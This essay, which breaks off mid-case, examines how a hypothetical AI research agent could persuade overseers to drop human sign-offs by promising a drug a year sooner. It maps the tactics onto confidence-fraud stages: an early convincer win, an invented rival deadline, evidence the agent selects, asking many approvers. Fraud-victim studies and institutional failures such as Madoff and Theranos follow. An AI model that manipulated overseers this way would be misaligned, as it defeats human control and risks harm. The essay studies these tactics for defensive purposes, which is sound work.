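# How a persuasive AI could win more autonomy by promising benefits, and what fraud research says about resisting it

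## The problem, and how a confidence fraud is built

An AI agent is a software system, built around one or more AI models, that takes actions as well as answering questions. It may run code, order materials or operate laboratory machines. An overseer is the person or body that decides what an AI system may do and checks what it did, such as a laboratory head, a safety committee or a regulator. Autonomy is what the system may do without a human approving each step, including its access to tools, money, data and computing power.

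People grant autonomy; it does not simply arrive as systems improve. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat it as a design decision separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a weak one can have a lot if its task is narrow. They grade agents by the role that remains for the user, from operator, who directs the work, through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. (Their own definition is a little narrower, since they count access to tools under a separate heading, agency.)

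In principle, overseers give an AI system more autonomy based on evidence of safety, such as how it has behaved, how much damage a mistake could do, and whether anyone could stop it in time. But the system can also offer something in return, such as a cure or a lead over a rival, and overseers may then grant the autonomy because of the offer rather than the evidence. The offer and the evidence are easy to confuse because both belong in the decision. A large benefit is a reason to accept a given risk, but overseers still need separate evidence of how large that risk is.

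At the extreme, such bargains could contribute to loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* uses this term for AI systems that operate beyond human control with no clear way for anyone to regain it. This includes cases where people cede control passively and cases where the AI works to undermine it. People may cede control because of competitive pressure and strong trust in the systems, according to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026). A bargain over permissions has elements of both kinds of case, since humans hand over the control themselves and the AI system may have asked for it. Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026), in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, examine how an AI system might win over its own overseers. The eight researchers they surveyed disagreed widely over which of five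 such scenarios was the riskiest.

### A drug, a year sooner

Suppose a drug company has connected an AI research agent to an automated laboratory. The agent proposes experiments, and a scientist approves each one before the machines run it. After some months, the agent tells the research director that it could deliver the company's lead drug a year sooner if it could run experiments without human approval. The director and the company's safety committee decide together whether to allow this. Agreeing would give the agent standing control of the instruments, the chemical stores and whatever budget the experiments use, though it asked only to skip the approval step. It could then make something toxic, ruin scarce samples or base months of work on a misreading, without a scientist checking each experiment first.

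The set-up is close to current practice. Sisson (2026) reports in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* that robots and AI already run experiments around the clock, in fields from battery chemistry to cancer therapies. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Aspuru-Guzik, 2026) describes an agent that chose and ran measurements on a chemical analysis instrument to find the best oxidant for making a dye. People set the limits of the campaign, and the design required authorisation for any operation that changed the state of the equipment. In a simulation that replayed the stored data, the agent needed about seven injections to reach the best condition, compared with an average of 14.5 in random order. So an agent can save time while working within limits that people set.

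Mistakes can spread quickly in such work. In *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake*, Mukherjee (2026) reports on a chemistry agent that made a small error and kept going, and asks what happens when a wrong answer becomes the basis for the next decision. A sign-off is one point where someone might catch the error.

The promised year is also hard to check. In mathematics a computer can often verify a candidate solution immediately and cheaply, but in biomedicine each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative, as Zitnik (2026) points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*. The committee might wait years to learn whether the saving was real, though the permission would take effect the same afternoon. The offer also leaves practical questions unanswered. According to *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, which the research institute Ai2 based on interviews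 with 17 scientists, someone who hands data analysis to an agent needs to understand which methods the agent used, which files it accessed and whether anyone can reproduce the results.

### The stages of a long con

In a confidence fraud, the fraudster wins the victim's trust, and the victim then willingly hands over something of value. The classic account is by a linguist who set out to record the slang of American confidence men and also learned their methods. *The Big Con* (Maurer, 1940) divides a long con into ten steps, which fall roughly into five stages. One of its cases, the "fight store" of about 1900, illustrates most of them. A gang staged a prize fight to cheat a single victim.

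The swindlers begin by finding a victim with money and looking into his affairs. For the fight store, a "roper" travelled the countryside and told his victim that he had chosen him for his dependability. The research agent does not need to search, since only a few people can sign. It may still matter whom it approaches first, because a director with a late project will probably judge the offer differently from a toxicologist.

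The story comes next, and it has to explain why easy money exists and why this particular man can have it. The roper posed as the mistreated secretary of a millionaire who bet heavily on his own prize fighter. He said the fighter had agreed to go down in the tenth round, but the secretary could not bet against his employer, so he needed a partner with cash. In the laboratory, an AI might say that instruments sit idle every night while proposals wait for a signature, that the idle nights add up to a year, and that only the permission it wants can free up that year. Fraud researchers use the term "phantom fixation" for what happens when a very large promised reward captures someone's attention and makes the cost and the doubts look small.

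Before making the large request, Maurer's swindlers let the victim make a substantial profit, which they called the convincer. In *On Cooling the Mark Out*, the sociologist Goffman (1952) likewise describes the victim winning some money before the operators persuade him to invest more. The committee's equivalent might be a harmless series of experiments that the agent runs alone over a weekend, with results that arrive early and hold up. Such a credibility-building win, a small early success that makes a later, larger request look safe, can work even if nobody staged it. Trust tends to grow with use anyway. New users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, give it full automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while users who have completed 750 sessions do so in over 40 per cent, according to Anthropic figures in Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*.

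Now the swindlers ask for the large stake. They work out how much the victim can raise, send him home to fetch it, and take it from him in what Maurer calls the big store, a fake betting club or broker's office where even the other customers are accomplices. One operator, Buck Boatwright, put the bets in a safe against the wall while the victim watched, but the safe had a second door at the back. In many cons, the swindlers also invent a crisis at this point so that the victim has to decide at once.

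The agent's large request is to end all sign-offs, perhaps with a warning that a rival company is about to file for approval and the committee must decide this week. If the committee judges the agent's record from the agent's own summaries and charts, and from experiments the agent picked, then, as in the big store, everything it sees comes from the party that wants the permission. The committee needs independent verification, which means checking a claim with evidence that the claimant neither produced nor selected.

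After the theft, the swindlers need the victim to stay quiet. In the fight store, the wrong man fell in the sixth round with blood pouring from his mouth, and a "doctor" pronounced him dead. Prize fighting was illegal in most states, and the victim, who now believed himself an accessory to manslaughter, left town as fast as everyone else. Maurer reports that confidence men and police officials agreed that about 90 per cent of victims of the big cons never complained to the police. Goffman adds pride as a second reason for silence. A man who joins a sure thing has committed himself to the belief that he is shrewd, and the loss shows him that he is not. One of the swindlers may therefore stay behind to console him, which is the "cooling out" of Goffman's title.

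In the laboratory, the year passes and the drug is no closer. The agent explains that the biology was harder than expected and that the saving is still possible. The director argued for the permission, so he has his own reasons to accept this explanation. Nobody writes an incident report or restores the sign-off requirement, and the next committee to receive such an offer never hears about this one.

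### Three cases that look alike

This story is told as a swindle, but much the same events could happen without any cheating. The agent may be deceiving the committee on purpose, with the year as bait. It may instead be overclaiming sincerely, because it has extrapolated from a few easy weeks or forgotten that working nights in the laboratory doesn't shorten a clinical trial, or its promise may be true.

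A detailed plan, a good early record and a confident tone look the same to the committee whether the proposal is honest or fraudulent. Goffman noted that an expectation can last a long time and still prove false even though the operators acted in good faith. A small win followed by a large request also proves little about fraud, because honest firms use the same sequence when they offer a trial period before a contract. Maurer thought the methods of confidence men differed from those of legitimate business "more in degree than in kind".

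The style of an argument doesn't settle whether its promise is true either. Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether by fair or unfair means. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving, pressuring or misleading by omission. Some authors use "persuasion" only for the fair kind, but *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) also uses the wider sense. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) similarly distinguish rational persuasion, which supplies relevant facts and sound reasons, from manipulation, which exploits biases or misrepresents information. They concede that the distinction is hard to sustain in practice, because many conversations contain both. An agent with a true promise might press the committee with an invented deadline,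 while an agent that is simply wrong might argue fairly from incomplete data.

The evidence that would distinguish the cases mostly arrives after the decision, so the committee needs a process that works tolerably well in all of them. Refusing every large offer protects against deception, but it makes patients wait an extra year for the drug when the promise is true. Screening the agent for lies may catch a deceiver but will miss an agent that sincerely overclaims. Even a reliable finding that the agent is honest, and right about the year, would not establish safety, because a faster programme can still poison someone. In every case, it helps to have the claim checked from outside and to keep small what the company stands to lose if the claim fails.

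### Where the comparison with fraud is weak

A swindler plans the stages of a fraud, but an AI system may go through the same stages without a plan. Easy experiments usually precede hard ones, for example, so early successes will precede large requests in almost any project. The comparison is therefore more useful for understanding the overseer than the agent. A person who has just seen a small success and now hears of a large prize will probably react in much the same way whether or not anyone arranged it. But it would be a mistake to infer that the agent had a motive merely because events followed Maurer's order.

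The agent is also less of a stranger than the roper was. Goffman separates the con, in which the con man builds a relationship with a private person in order to cheat them, from white-collar crime, in which people who once faithfully filled positions of trust in organisations come to abuse them. An agent that has done months of useful work resembles the trusted employee at least as much as the con man. It may also start with some unearned trust. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount contrary information. In one experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they held more favourable attitudes towards AI.

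An AI system can also talk to many people at once, whereas a con team concentrates on one victim. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that it can adjust to each listener during the exchange and work in small, sometimes unnoticeable steps over a long interaction, and that humans do not review most of these conversations. A single harmful tendency in a widely used model could therefore affect many committees in the same week.

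Other differences favour the overseer. A company can test its agent in advance, which fraud victims could not do with a swindler. It can put copies of the agent before mock committees, vary how much the agent stands to gain, and see whether its claims grow to match. It can also read the agent's logs and, to some extent, examine the model's internal workings. Most fraud victims could not get their money back, but a company can withdraw a permission, although this does not undo an experiment that has already released something harmful.

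The comparison is perhaps most doubtful when it comes to the victim's character. Maurer held that a confidence man succeeds only because his victim is dishonest and thinks he is joining a fraud on somebody else. The research director is not trying to cheat anyone, so on Maurer's view an honest overseer would have little to learn from the con. But *Con men and their enablers* (Huang and Orbach, 2018) argues that cons work by inducing errors of judgement, which come chiefly from imperfect information and cognitive biases, and an honest committee can make those errors too.

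## Which people lose money to large promised payoffs

Maurer learned about victims from the men who robbed them. Later researchers interviewed victims directly, mostly by telephone, and compared them with people who had lost nothing. Investment fraud, which promises a large return, is the closest match to the research agent's offer. Its victims bear little resemblance to the popular image of a lonely, confused pensioner, though victims of lottery fraud sometimes fit it.

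### A survey of verified victims

The Consumer Fraud Research Group wrote its *Investor Fraud Study Final Report* (2006) for the education foundation of NASD, which then oversaw American stockbrokers. Besides analysing recordings of fraud pitches, the group ran a survey comparing 150 randomly selected adults over 45 with 165 victims listed by a call centre for fraud victims. The researchers confirmed that each victim had lost at least $1,000, and some had lost more than $1 million. Judging by the report's percentages, about 71 had lost money to investment fraud and 94 to lottery fraud.

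The researchers asked everyone eight questions about money, such as what happens to bond prices when interest rates rise (they fall) and whether mutual funds pay a guaranteed return (they don't). The investment victims scored highest, although the researchers had expected them to know less than other people, and the lottery victims scored lowest. The non-victims also fell between the two groups of victims in education, income and living arrangements.

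| | Investment victims | Non-victims | Lottery victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial questions answered correctly | 57.8% | 41.0% | 31.5% |
| College degree or more | 68.6% | 37.2% | 23.7% |
| Income under $30,000 | 25.9% | 43.6% | 61.8% |
| Living alone | 28.2% | 41.2% | 57.0% |
| Refused to take the survey | 50.2% | 78.1% | 58.8% |

The investment victims' lead on the financial questions is about 17 percentage points according to the report's own figures, although its text gives almost 27. Part of that lead probably exists because the victims were investors and many of the non-victims were not. To allow for this, the researchers picked out 73 "likely active investors" among the non-victims, who met at least two of five conditions, such as having a degree, a retirement plan or a stockbroker. This subgroup scored 48.3 per cent, which cuts the lead to about 9 points and leaves it just short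 of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059). The definition is loose, since a well-paid graduate would qualify without having bought a share.

So the study is good evidence that investment fraud victims are not unusually ignorant, and weaker evidence that they know more than other investors. Some of them may also have learned about bonds after losing their money. In a second survey, of 125 investment fraud victims and 258 non-victims, the victims again did better on financial knowledge but were worse at recognising the lines con men use.

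The investment victims were more likely than both the non-victims and the active investors to say that they relied on their own experience and knowledge when making decisions. More of them had gone to a free investment seminar. The refusal rates in the table may be another sign of openness, because people who agree to answer a stranger's questions over the phone may also be willing to listen to a stranger's offer.

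The investment victims were more likely than the non-victims to report a recent job loss (about 23 per cent against 9 per cent) and a serious illness or injury of their own (52 per cent against 36 per cent). The survey was taken after the fraud, so it can't show whether the stress of such events came first and made the victims vulnerable. Some of the other troubles on the survey's list, such as foreclosure or a decline in finances, could easily have resulted from the fraud.

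Depending on how the researchers worded the question, only 20 to 60 per cent of these verified victims said that anyone had defrauded them. Some of the rest were embarrassed, and others did not realise what had happened. Any survey that asks people whether they have lost money to fraud will therefore count many victims as non-victims. The comparison group of 150 may also have included a few victims.

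### Victims compared with other investors

Comparing victims of investment fraud with the general public cannot show whether a trait is typical of victims or of investors in general. *Profiling Victims of Investment Fraud* (DeLiema, Shadel and colleagues, 2020) therefore compared 214 known victims with 813 general investors reached by dialling random numbers. The victims were older, more often male and more materialistic. They traded shares more often and bought more investments through unsolicited calls, emails, television advertisements and "free lunch" seminars. They were less likely to invest on the recommendation of someone they knew.

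AARP, the American organisation for older people, supplied the victims' names from its database and published figures from the same 2016 survey. Victims and other investors differed most in how often they made investment decisions, with 42 per cent of victims making five or more a year, against 11 per cent of the others. Among victims, 58 per cent received at least one investment sales call a month, compared with 32 per cent of the others. Victims were also more likely to agree that the most profitable returns often come from investments the government does not regulate (48 against 30 per cent) and that acquiring money is among life's most important achievements (60 against 41 per cent).

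These large differences do not all have the same explanation. A taste for unregulated investments looks like an attitude people have before they receive an offer. The sales calls could be a cause or a consequence of the fraud, since fraudsters may well call someone again after that person has paid. Frequent trading could reflect overconfidence, which means rating one's own judgement higher than a test of it supports. It also gives people more chances to be wrong, however good their judgement is.

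### No single profile

The fullest recent review is *The Scammers' Psychological Warfare* by Hanoch, Wood and colleagues (2026), in the journal *Psychological Science in the Public Interest*. Police Professional's *Who fraudsters really target* (2026) appears to summarise the same review for police officers, although it names a different journal. According to the magazine, a large European study found that higher education predicted victimisation in six types of fraud. But the review quotes that study, a Dutch survey of close to 3,000 people, as finding that educated people had more *exposure* to the six types. Much of the disagreement in this field depends on the difference between encountering fraud and falling for it.

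Whether older people are more vulnerable to fraud depends on the data used. Middle-aged people report the most fraud in several surveys, including a European one of nearly 30,000 people where reports peaked between the ages of 35 and 54. But one team merged databases, covering 20 years, that American investigators had seized from mail-fraud operations, and found that a victim's odds of responding to another scam rose with age. Hanoch and colleagues suggest that older people may be less willing to admit a loss, or may not recognise it as fraud, and that surveys often leave out people with dementia. Older victims also lose more each time. In complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission in 2024, the median loss was $1,450 for people aged 80 and over, compared with about $450 to $500 for those aged 20 to 59.

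Income and education show no consistent pattern either. In one British survey, people with a household income of £50,000 were almost twice as likely to report fraud as those with less than £10,000, but the Dutch survey found no link with income. Fraud was more common among people with more education in several studies, less common in some, and unrelated to education in others. Fraudsters may prefer to target people with money, who also tend to have degrees.

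Impulsivity is a more reliable predictor. Low self-control predicted losses or compliance in several studies, including an analysis of more than 11,000 internet users, though at least one study had a conflicting result. A general taste for risk is less reliable. In two sets of experiments, people's perceptions of the particular offer's risks and rewards best predicted their willingness to respond.

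Who loses money also depends on the type of fraud. Men report more investment fraud, while women report more consumer fraud in some studies and more romance fraud in others. Younger people tend to fall for fake job offers and online shopping scams, and older people for fake technical support and lotteries. *The Scams Among Us*, an earlier review, reported mixed results for age and risk-taking, and newer studies have not identified a single type of victim.

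Beliefs about the world might also affect who loses money. DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues (2025), in *Exposed to Scams*, surveyed 3,087 American adults online, of whom 19 per cent reported losing money to a scam in the previous year. The figure was 25 per cent among those who most strongly saw wealth as a contest in which one person's gain is another's loss, and 14 per cent among those who held this view most weakly. After the researchers controlled for demographic factors, the gap narrowed to 21 against 14 per cent. Deference to authority made no detectable difference. The researchers acknowledge that being cheated could itself lead someone to see life as a contest, so the finding needs more study before anyone relies on it.

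### Does financial knowledge protect?

Even with the 2006 result, the evidence is mixed on whether knowing about investing or fraud protects people. *Financial frauds’ victim profiles in developing countries* (2022) cites several studies in which people who knew little about either were more likely to become victims. In one of these, a 2007 AARP study, almost 75 per cent of the victims interviewed knew little about investing. The review also cites work by Lea and colleagues for the opposite view, that prior knowledge raises the risk.

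Hanoch and colleagues report similarly conflicting findings, sometimes from a single dataset. Of three teams that used the China Household Finance Survey, one found that financially literate people were better at detecting fraud, another found a U-shaped relationship between financial literacy and victimisation, and the third found that financially literate people were more often victims. In a sample of more than 6,000 Spaniards, those with higher financial literacy encountered more fraudulent offers, and their knowledge did not protect them from losing money.

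Differences in how many fraudulent offers people receive can produce both kinds of result. Suppose that knowledgeable people receive ten fraudulent offers a year and accept one in a hundred, while less knowledgeable people receive three and accept one in fifty. Knowledge halves the risk from each offer, but about 10 per cent of the knowledgeable group lose money in a year, compared with 6 per cent of the others. A survey of victims would therefore show that they are well informed, while an experiment that gave everybody the same offer would show that knowledge protects people. Published results tend to support the protective effect. In two experimental studies, people with better literacy were less willing to respond to fraudulent offers, although in another study, people who were better with numbers rated implausible advertisements as more credible.

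Self-selection adds to the problem. People with no savings have none to lose in a fake share issue, while people who like investing learn about it but also attend seminars and take calls from brokers, which can expose them to fraud. Under-reporting can bias the comparison in either direction. Knowledge will look dangerous if knowledgeable victims realise sooner that they have been cheated and so are more likely to say so, but it will look protective if they are more embarrassed and many are counted as non-victims. According to the review, close to 90 per cent of victims report to no agency, much the same as Maurer's figure.

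Researchers could make progress by measuring separately whether people are targeted, engage with a fraudster and lose money. Başaran Şahin, Valdes and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing Adults' Familiarity With Financial Fraud*, asked 1,509 Americans to list the fraud schemes and tactics they knew, and related their answers to these three outcomes. For now, financial knowledge probably helps people somewhat in resisting a given offer, but not enough to make up for receiving many more offers. It may also give people a false sense of security.

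### Why some fraudsters want most people to say no

Besides choosing their victims, fraudsters can write offers that lead victims to select themselves. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012) asked why the senders of a notorious type of scam email are so unimaginative. Of the emails catalogued on one website, 51 per cent named Nigeria as the source of the money, although many readers already associated the country with fraud.

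His answer begins with costs. Sending the first email costs almost nothing, but everyone who replies needs a long correspondence, and most of them will eventually become suspicious and stop. Call the cost of working on one person C, the net gain from a person who pays G, and the share of people who would pay d. Working on everybody is profitable only if

d > C / (G + C).

If one person in a hundred would pay, then G has to be more than 99 times C. Herley thought the true share for this scam was perhaps one in 10,000 or lower, so the fraudster has to avoid wasting effort on everybody else. An absurd email helps because people who recognise the story, look it up or ask a sensible friend will ignore it. The few who still reply are the most likely to pay. A more believable email would get more replies, including more from people who would pay, but it would earn less overall.

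In Herley's economic model, when fewer people would pay, the most profitable strategy also reaches a much smaller share of them. In one worked example, a successful approach gains nine times what a failed one costs. If 10 per cent of people would pay, the most profitable strategy reaches about 82 per cent of those people. If 1 per cent would pay, it reaches only 34 per cent, and the number of victims falls almost 24-fold. Herley did not test the model by asking fraudsters what they intended, but it explains why a pitch that nearly everyone finds ridiculous can survive for decades.

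The argument depends on labour being expensive. Schneier and Raghavan (2023), in *LLMs and Phishing*, predicted that language models would remove this constraint, because one person with a laptop could run thousands of scam conversations at once. The fraudster would no longer need to put off doubters and could use a subtler story that draws in more people. Some evidence now suggests that software can do this work. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), researchers ran week-long text conversations with volunteers and then made a request. Of those talking to an AI agent, 46 per cent complied, compared with 18 per cent for human operators. The study had only 22 volunteers, according to WIRED's *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (2026), so the size of the difference is very uncertain. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) points out that an AI-run scam still pays for the computation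 behind every conversation, and so needs cheap models, good targeting or large payoffs.

An AI system seeking more autonomy may need very little effort to ask one more person, so overseers should not expect a bad offer to sound absurd. The system is also more likely to get approval if it can ask many people. Suppose any one of 20 managers could approve the research agent's request, and each independently had a 5 per cent chance of saying yes. The chance that at least one would agree is about 64 per cent. If many copies of an agent routinely make such requests across a company or an industry, permissions will tend to come from the people most willing to give them.

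Herley's inequality also suggests a remedy, which is to raise C, the cost of a failed attempt. Asking everyone is then worthwhile only if a larger share of people are willing. The agent loses nothing if nobody records a refusal, but if every other approver can see it, the next attempt is harder.

### Which traits an overseer might share

None of these surveys included people who approve permissions for AI systems, so any lesson for them is an inference. Openness to offers probably matters for them too, but the director and the safety committee can't refuse to listen the way an investor can hang up on a salesman, because reading the agent's proposals is their job. Like frequent traders, they make many decisions a year and could make a mistake in each one.

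Relying on one's own judgement seems to carry over more directly to dealing with a persuasive AI. The investment victims who trusted their own experience and knowledge were mostly educated people with some reason for that trust. A research director who has brought several drugs to market has at least as much reason for it, and may see little need to ask a toxicologist.

The evidence on deciding in private is more mixed. Herley's reasoning and the 2020 survey both suggest that people who listen to others are safer. But the 2022 review describes interviews with 31 victims of investment fraud, in which Harvey and colleagues found that many had looked for information and consulted experts, family or friends. What they learned was inconclusive or even supported the fraud. According to the same review, most victims joined fraudulent schemes because relatives, friends or acquaintances persuaded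 them. These are different types of fraud. A cold caller does best with someone who consults nobody, while a pyramid scheme spreads through people who trust each other. Asking five colleagues would help the laboratory director only if at least one of them had evidence that did not come from the agent.

Most of the demographic traits linked to fraud losses do not apply to people overseeing an AI. Age, sex, wealth and living alone partly reflect whom fraudsters can reach and what they can steal, whereas an AI seeking more autonomy needs approval, not the overseer's savings. Personal impulsivity may also matter less in a committee that meets on fixed dates, unless someone persuades it to decide early. The Association for Psychological Science's *To Fight Fraud, Psychological Scientists Issue a Call to Arms* quotes a commentary in which Stanley and Smith argue against static profiles of people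 at risk and for studying how people, surroundings and technology combine to create "exploitable moments". If they are right, a company would gain little by choosing overseers by personality.

The "providers" in Harvey's interviews had only a low to medium appetite for risk, yet they suffered the greatest financial and emotional harm of the four types he described. Other people's needs can push a cautious person into a large gamble, and the director may feel similar pressure from patients waiting for a drug. He also has less to lose than the providers, who were risking their own money.

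## Which institutions are taken in, and what failed inside them

Unlike an investor who answers a cold call, the research director works inside an organisation with committees, spending limits and auditors, so a fraudster has to get past several people and some written rules. A small bank, a financial regulator, a pharmacy chain and a national oil company all had such protections and still accepted false claims. In each case, someone could have exposed the claim with a check that was already available and usually cheap.

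### Heartland: a limit that staff ignored

Heartland Tri-State Bank, based in Elkhart, a Kansas town of about 2,000 people, lent mostly to farmers. It had about $139 million in assets in March 2023 and failed four months later. Its chief executive, Shan Hanes, had fallen for a "pig butchering" scam, in which a scammer befriends the victim online, introduces a supposedly lucrative cryptocurrency investment, shows invented returns and asks for larger and larger deposits.

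The fullest account is the Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Heartland Tri-State Bank* (2024), written by the central bank's inspector general. Hanes was making small cryptocurrency transactions by January 2023, some of them apparently with his own money. Between 30 May and 7 July he sent out about $47.1 million of the bank's money in ten wire transfers. (The FDIC OIG's *Former CEO of failed bank sentenced to prison* gives the same total but counts 11 transfers.)

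These transfers looked nothing like the bank's normal business. In April 2022, Heartland had made 16 outgoing transfers, only one of them above $1 million. All ten of Hanes's were above $1 million, and the largest was $10.3 million. The paperwork named a cryptocurrency platform. The bank also had to borrow to pay for them. It had no borrowings at the end of March, but by late July it had drawn about $24 million from a credit line at another bank, leaving only $700,000 unused. It had also borrowed about $21 million from a federal home loan bank, which it hadn't used in the previous three years.

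Heartland had a rule that should have stopped most of this. Until 24 June, its wire system limited each sender to $5 million a day, and three of the first seven transfers exceeded that limit. That day, the board cut the limit to $3 million and required an officer to approve every wire and more than one employee to complete it. The last three transfers all exceeded the new limit, one of them by $5 million.

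The employees did follow the rule that more than one person must approve a transfer, but it made no difference because the approvers all worked for Hanes. One of them, the chief financial officer, was also the compliance officer responsible for reporting suspicious activity. The inspector general found no evidence that anyone had assessed whether to report the transfers until that officer contacted the regulators on 21 July, two weeks after the last transfer.

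The problem at Heartland was more that people kept quiet than that warnings were ignored. Hanes had worked at the bank and its predecessor for about 30 years, was one of its larger shareholders and held leading positions in banking associations and local organisations. The inspector general concluded that his standing made his subordinates reluctant to question him. Six of the nine directors were from outside the bank, mostly farmers and local business owners. According to *A Dominant CEO* (McCormick, 2024), they apparently trusted the executives to follow the policies and tell them what they needed to know. No rule required the board to approve exceptions to the limit.

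Outside examiners had judged the bank's internal controls adequate in every examination from 2017 to 2022. Two of their reports described Hanes as a dominant official, which the examiners did not consider unusual for a small bank. In 2019 they told the board to document its yearly review of the wire limits, and it did. But the examiners could not tell from good paperwork whether a subordinate would refuse an order from the chief executive.

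Hanes, who had himself been scammed, pleaded guilty to embezzlement and was sentenced to 293 months in prison. The bank's investors lost $9 million. The scammers only had to persuade Hanes, because he could give orders to everyone else. The drug company has the same weakness if the members of its safety committee report to the research director, because their five signatures might then all rest on one person's judgement.

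### Madoff: examiners who asked the suspect

Bernard Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme, which pays existing investors with money from new ones, until he confessed in December 2008. He offered his investors remarkably steady returns. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, was supposed to catch him but failed, even though he had offered it nothing. Oversight can therefore fail even when the overseers don't expect to benefit.

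Many people doubted Madoff. In *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*, the SEC's inspector general (Kotz, 2009) counted six substantive complaints between 1992 and 2008 and two sceptical articles in reputable publications. The SEC received one of the complaints in three versions over five years. The last version, titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", listed about 30 warning signs. In 2004, SEC examiners came across internal emails from another firm whose staff had looked into their own investment with Madoff. The staff explained step by step that he could not be trading options as he claimed, because the exchanges did not handle enough volume and it was inconceivable that he had found anyone to take the other side of such trades in private.

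The SEC carried out three examinations and two investigations related to Madoff's investment business. The experts Kotz hired said that the most critical step in examining a possible Ponzi scheme is to verify the trades with an independent third party. The SEC never did this, although its staff came close several times.

- In 1992, examiners wanted the records of the Depository Trust Company, a central record-keeper for share holdings, but they obtained them from Madoff instead of from the company.
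- In 2004 and 2005, two SEC offices ran almost identical examinations without knowing about each other, until Madoff told one of the teams. One team drafted a letter asking the brokers' regulator, NASD, for trading data but never sent it, on the grounds that the data would take too long to review.
- In the other examination, an official wrote to a financial institution that Madoff said he used to clear his trades. It replied that his account had no activity in the period. The official did not follow this up, and the examiners on the case testified that they never saw the reply.
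- Staff investigating the 2005 complaint asked NASD whether Madoff held any options on a certain date. They learned that he held none and took no further steps.

In the last two instances, the SEC did ask an outsider, and the answers contradicted Madoff. These checks still failed because nobody was required to act on the answers.

Madoff expected the SEC to catch him. According to the ABA Journal, he later told the inspector general's office that he had thought it was "game over" because the SEC would call the Depository Trust Company on Monday morning. In a follow-up review (SEC, 2009), outside experts repeated parts of the examinations and showed that the right data would have uncovered the fraud.

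Kotz found no evidence that money, family connections or pressure from senior officials had influenced the examiners' work. The examiners were relatively inexperienced, and they concentrated on front-running (trading ahead of customers' orders) rather than the fraud Madoff was committing. The later investigation dealt mostly with whether he should register as an investment adviser. When the staff caught him in contradictions, they often asked him to explain and then accepted his answers.

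Several private firms with no legal power to demand documents saw the same warning signs and decided not to invest. One reason may be that an investor can decline on suspicion alone, while a regulator has to build a case. A safety committee considering a request for autonomy is in the investor's position, because it can refuse or wait without proving that the agent is deceiving anyone.

The SEC's examinations probably did some harm as well. Madoff reassured hesitant potential investors by telling them that the SEC had examined his operations. An AI agent that has passed one shallow review could cite it to the next committee in the same way, and might do so sincerely.

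### Theranos: a device that never arrived

Theranos, a Californian start-up, said its machine could run a wide range of laboratory tests on a few drops of blood. The American pharmacy chain Walgreens wanted to offer these tests in its shops. The evidence on how Walgreens decided is weaker than in the other cases because it comes mainly from a 2016 Wall Street Journal investigation, not an official inquiry. The newspaper interviewed Walgreens officials, advisers and former Theranos employees, according to *Where the Walgreens-Theranos partnership went wrong* in Becker's Hospital Review.

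Walgreens sensibly enlisted Johns Hopkins University to help evaluate Theranos's technology. In the spring of 2011, Theranos founder Elizabeth Holmes arrived there with a machine and thick binders of data. A Hopkins scientist told her that his researchers needed the device in their own laboratory to verify it, according to the Journal article quoted in California Healthline's *Beginning Days Of Walgreens-Theranos Partnership In The Spotlight*. Theranos agreed to send one but never did.

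A Walgreens vice-president eventually obtained a prototype with some test kits. But it gave results such as "high" or "low" instead of numbers, so they were hard to compare with results from other commercial tests. That summer, Walgreens executives and consultants toured the Theranos headquarters. Their hosts escorted them everywhere, even to the toilets, and did not let the consultants into the laboratories.

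Some executives and outside advisers had doubts, but Walgreens signed an initial agreement because it feared that Theranos would otherwise go to a competitor. Walgreens decided to go ahead after the grocery chain Safeway began making its own deal and a federal agency certified that Theranos met the standards for testing human blood samples. Neither development was the direct comparison the Hopkins scientist had asked to make, though both may have looked like endorsements.

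In fearing that it would lose the deal, Walgreens also assumed that the machine worked, which it had not established. If the machine worked, the deal might have given a rival a large advantage, but otherwise the rival would only have lost money and been embarrassed. A warning that a competitor is about to give its research agent full autonomy has the same flaw, because the competitor gains nothing unless the agent can do what it promises.

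Walgreens put at least $50 million into its partnership with Theranos, according to Fortune (2016), and opened 40 of its Arizona stores to the company. *Walgreens' Execs Ignored Doubts in Theranos' Technology in Fear of Deal Crumbling* (Keown, 2016) reports that Walgreens began to learn of the devices' problems from the media. Federal regulators then found that practices at one Theranos laboratory put patients in immediate jeopardy, and Theranos invalidated two years of test results. Walgreens still hesitated to end the contract because it feared Theranos would sue. When Walgreens sued later that year, Theranos replied that Walgreens had mishandled the partnership and caused Theranos significant harm (Fortune, 2016).

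No single person seems to have dominated the decision. Fox Business' *Why Theranos-Walgreens Relationship Is on the Rocks* lists three executives involved in the 2013 deal: the chief executive, the chief financial officer and the president of the pharmacy business. Involving several senior people does not help much if they all fear the same competitor.

### Elf: an invention too secret to test

In 1976, when France was anxious about its oil supplies, two inventors approached the state-owned oil company Elf-Aquitaine. Alain de Villegas was a Belgian count with an engineering degree, and his Italian partner, Aldo Bonassoli, had repaired televisions. They said they had a device that could detect oil deep underground from an aircraft. Elf's managers saw a great national advantage in this, according to the petroleum geologists' association AAPG. When the inventors added that the device could find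 submerged nuclear submarines, it became a military secret as well as a commercial one.

Elf paid 200 million Swiss francs (more than $80 million) under a first contract in 1976 and 250 million (about $130 million) under a second in 1978, according to The Nation's *Auto Workers and ‘Sniffing Planes’*. The inventors would not let Elf's engineers examine the equipment. They said it gave off dangerous radiation or was too secret, and if the questions continued, they threatened to sell it to the Americans.

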